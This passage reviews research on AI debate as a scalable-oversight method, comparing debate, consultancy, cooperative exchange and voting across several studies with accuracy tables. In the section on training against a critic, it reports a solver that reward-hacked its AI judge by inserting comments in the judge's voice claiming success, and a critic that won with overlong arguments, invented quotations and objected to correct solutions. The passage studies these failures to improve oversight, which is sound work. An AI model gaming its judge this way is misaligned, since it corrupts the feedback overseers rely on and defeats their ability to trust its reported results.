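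To control for computation, the researchers also gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but longer thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

In Arcadia's study, unlike the one by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles. The judges may explain the difference. Arcadia's judge had to give its verdict in a single token, without reasoning, so it could hardly check a critique itself and may have needed the proposer to answer it.

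### Training against a critic

A solver in training can invent new ways to fool a judge, which a solver choosing among 50 ready-made solutions cannot do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the full training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards a model according to an AI judge's verdicts. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

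The solver was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In the baseline, the judge read the solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a short critique. The judge voted eight times on each case. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The same network acted as both solver and critic, and learned from both roles.

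Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments in the judge's voice saying that the solution had passed. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
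|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful, because a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Some of the stability could come from slower learning, though, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debates to keep them stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But slower learning would not obviously explain the higher peak, and the solver in the debates did not show the hacking seen in the baseline, even late in training.

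This study gives the best evidence that an opponent that adapts helps. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic, or worse. Averaging over votes can't explain the difference either, because the judge voted eight times in every arrangement.

The result also fits poorly with a theoretical argument in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026). Young models the value of debate by how far the debaters' knowledge diverges, and proves that when their training data is identical, debate reduces to something like RLAIF. But both players in this result were the same network, and debate still did better than RLAIF. The critic may have helped mainly by making the judge harder to fool, which doesn't require knowing anything the solver doesn't.

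Opposition also caused problems. Before the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments, it won nearly every debate by writing long ones, which the judge mistook for good ones. Limits of up to 150 words restrained the critic here, and the researchers now expect critics to hack the judge unless something restrains them. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the solver lost, so it learned to object anyway. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

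A helpful critic might avoid this, but the researchers found it hard to train one. The critic learned to classify fixed solutions accurately when they trained it on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. With this judge, the solver's rebuttal helped, bringing accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. This fits the results from Arcadia's single-token judge. But the debaters also behaved worse with the weakened judge. The critic invented quotations, and the solver answered in capital letters.

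### Advisers that can change their minds

If the benefit comes from a second opinion, the two advisers needn't be opponents. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a cooperative exchange in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They took difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects, and kept 620 on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In a debate, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux (the premise or step on which their disagreement depended), and either could adopt the other's answer. The exchange ended when they agreed or ran out of turns. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

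The table shows average accuracy across three sets of questions and two judges.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

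The cooperative exchange beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, questions and judge. Double consultancy, which has no exchange, beat debate in 8 of the 12. In two of those 8, both on the hardest questions, it also beat the cooperative exchange.

With debate, the judge's accuracy was 49.2%, 30 points higher than the judge scored alone. But one of the two advisers was always right, so a judge that tossed a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. The whole gain could therefore come from narrowing the options to two, and on average the arguments did not help the judge choose between them.

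Jiang and colleagues give a simple account of why cooperation can do better. Let T be the probability that the advisers agree on the right answer, F the probability that they agree on the wrong one, and q the probability that the judge picks the right answer when they still disagree. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, its accuracy is

T + q(1 − T − F)

Debaters may not change sides, so in a debate T and F are zero and accuracy equals q. If q is the same in both formats, cooperation is more accurate when T/(T + F) is greater than q, meaning the advisers' agreements are right more often than the judge's own choices. If the judge is close to guessing, agreements that are right only a little more often than chance can be enough.

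The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so the judge had almost no effect on the outcome. The method works by letting the better-informed adviser convince the other, and its success depended heavily on which models were paired. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 did 2.7 points better than Kimi's first answers alone. GPT-4o and Claude did 7.9 points worse than Claude's first answers alone, and on the hardest questions the exchange cut accuracy from 63.6% to about 38%.

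So the results favour getting a second opinion over having advisers oppose each other, but only for advisers that try to answer correctly. The researchers assume this and say that neither method would protect a judge from fundamentally dishonest models. None of the advisers had been trained to win. An adviser that had been could refuse to concede, or mislead its partner into conceding, and a judge that accepts every agreement would not notice.

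### Factual claims

On questions of fact, the judge can read the whole claim and still lack the knowledge to assess it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Before and after a session with GPT-4o, these judges assessed whether specific claims were true. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies of three rounds each, and judges could ask questions.

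Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest for people with mainstream views, who were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. People were also less likely to abandon a correct answer after a debate than after a consultancy. Among those with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

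But the consultants argued for a randomly assigned side. The study's combined results for different kinds of session show that people were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant argue for the true side, and 37% after hearing one argue for the false side. On those figures, an adviser free to choose its side would match debate if it was right about 70% of the time (compared with about 86% in the hidden-story experiment by Michael and colleagues), assuming people trusted it to the same degree. Rahman and colleagues did not test such an adviser. They also gave the models reference sources to cite, so some of the improvement may have come from evidence that the judges had not seen. In that respect the study is more like the experiments with hidden stories than those with code.

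In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar topics, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and a false one, and each participant judged one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with an assigned consultant.

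The contrast between the two groups looks sharper than it is because the debate group started ten points lower, below chance, and had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 people in one group and 80 in the other. With groups of that size, the 8.9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). Debate helped people improve from where they started, but this study provides only weak evidence that it works better than a consultant.

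AI judges reacted very differently to the same debates.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the model judges had little to learn, because the relevant facts were probably in their training data. A debate always includes a case for the falsehood, and listening to it can only make a judge that already knows the answer less accurate. Gemma's accuracy fell to about chance, which suggests it could not tell a good argument from a bad one. The human judges knew less than the models, so they had more to gain from hearing the true side's case. That gain comes from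 information, and the study did not test a neutral adviser or double consultancy, so it cannot show whether the information had to come from two opponents.

### Counting votes

Choi and colleagues found that when several models discuss a question and then vote, most of the benefit comes from the vote. That explanation applies only partly to debate with a judge. A vote needs several answers to count, and two advisers who disagree produce a tie. A vote also reflects what the strong models believe, whereas a judged debate has to help a weaker judge recognise a correct answer. If most of the strong models make the same mistake, voting will confirm it, but a single critic with a counterexample may expose it.

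Carro and colleagues tested whether combining judges' votes improves accuracy. After reading debates, individual people were right about 61% of the time, compared with 62.5% for majority votes and 65.3% for votes weighted by confidence. Most of the improvement over people's initial answers therefore came before the votes were combined. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that began with a correct majority abandoned the right answer.

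Repeated checking could still explain part of the gains on code and logic. In their main comparisons, Elasky and colleagues give the judge one critic's opinion, but they do not let the judge check the answer several times and take the majority of its own verdicts. If that worked as well as hearing the critic, the judge would not need an opponent or a stronger adviser.
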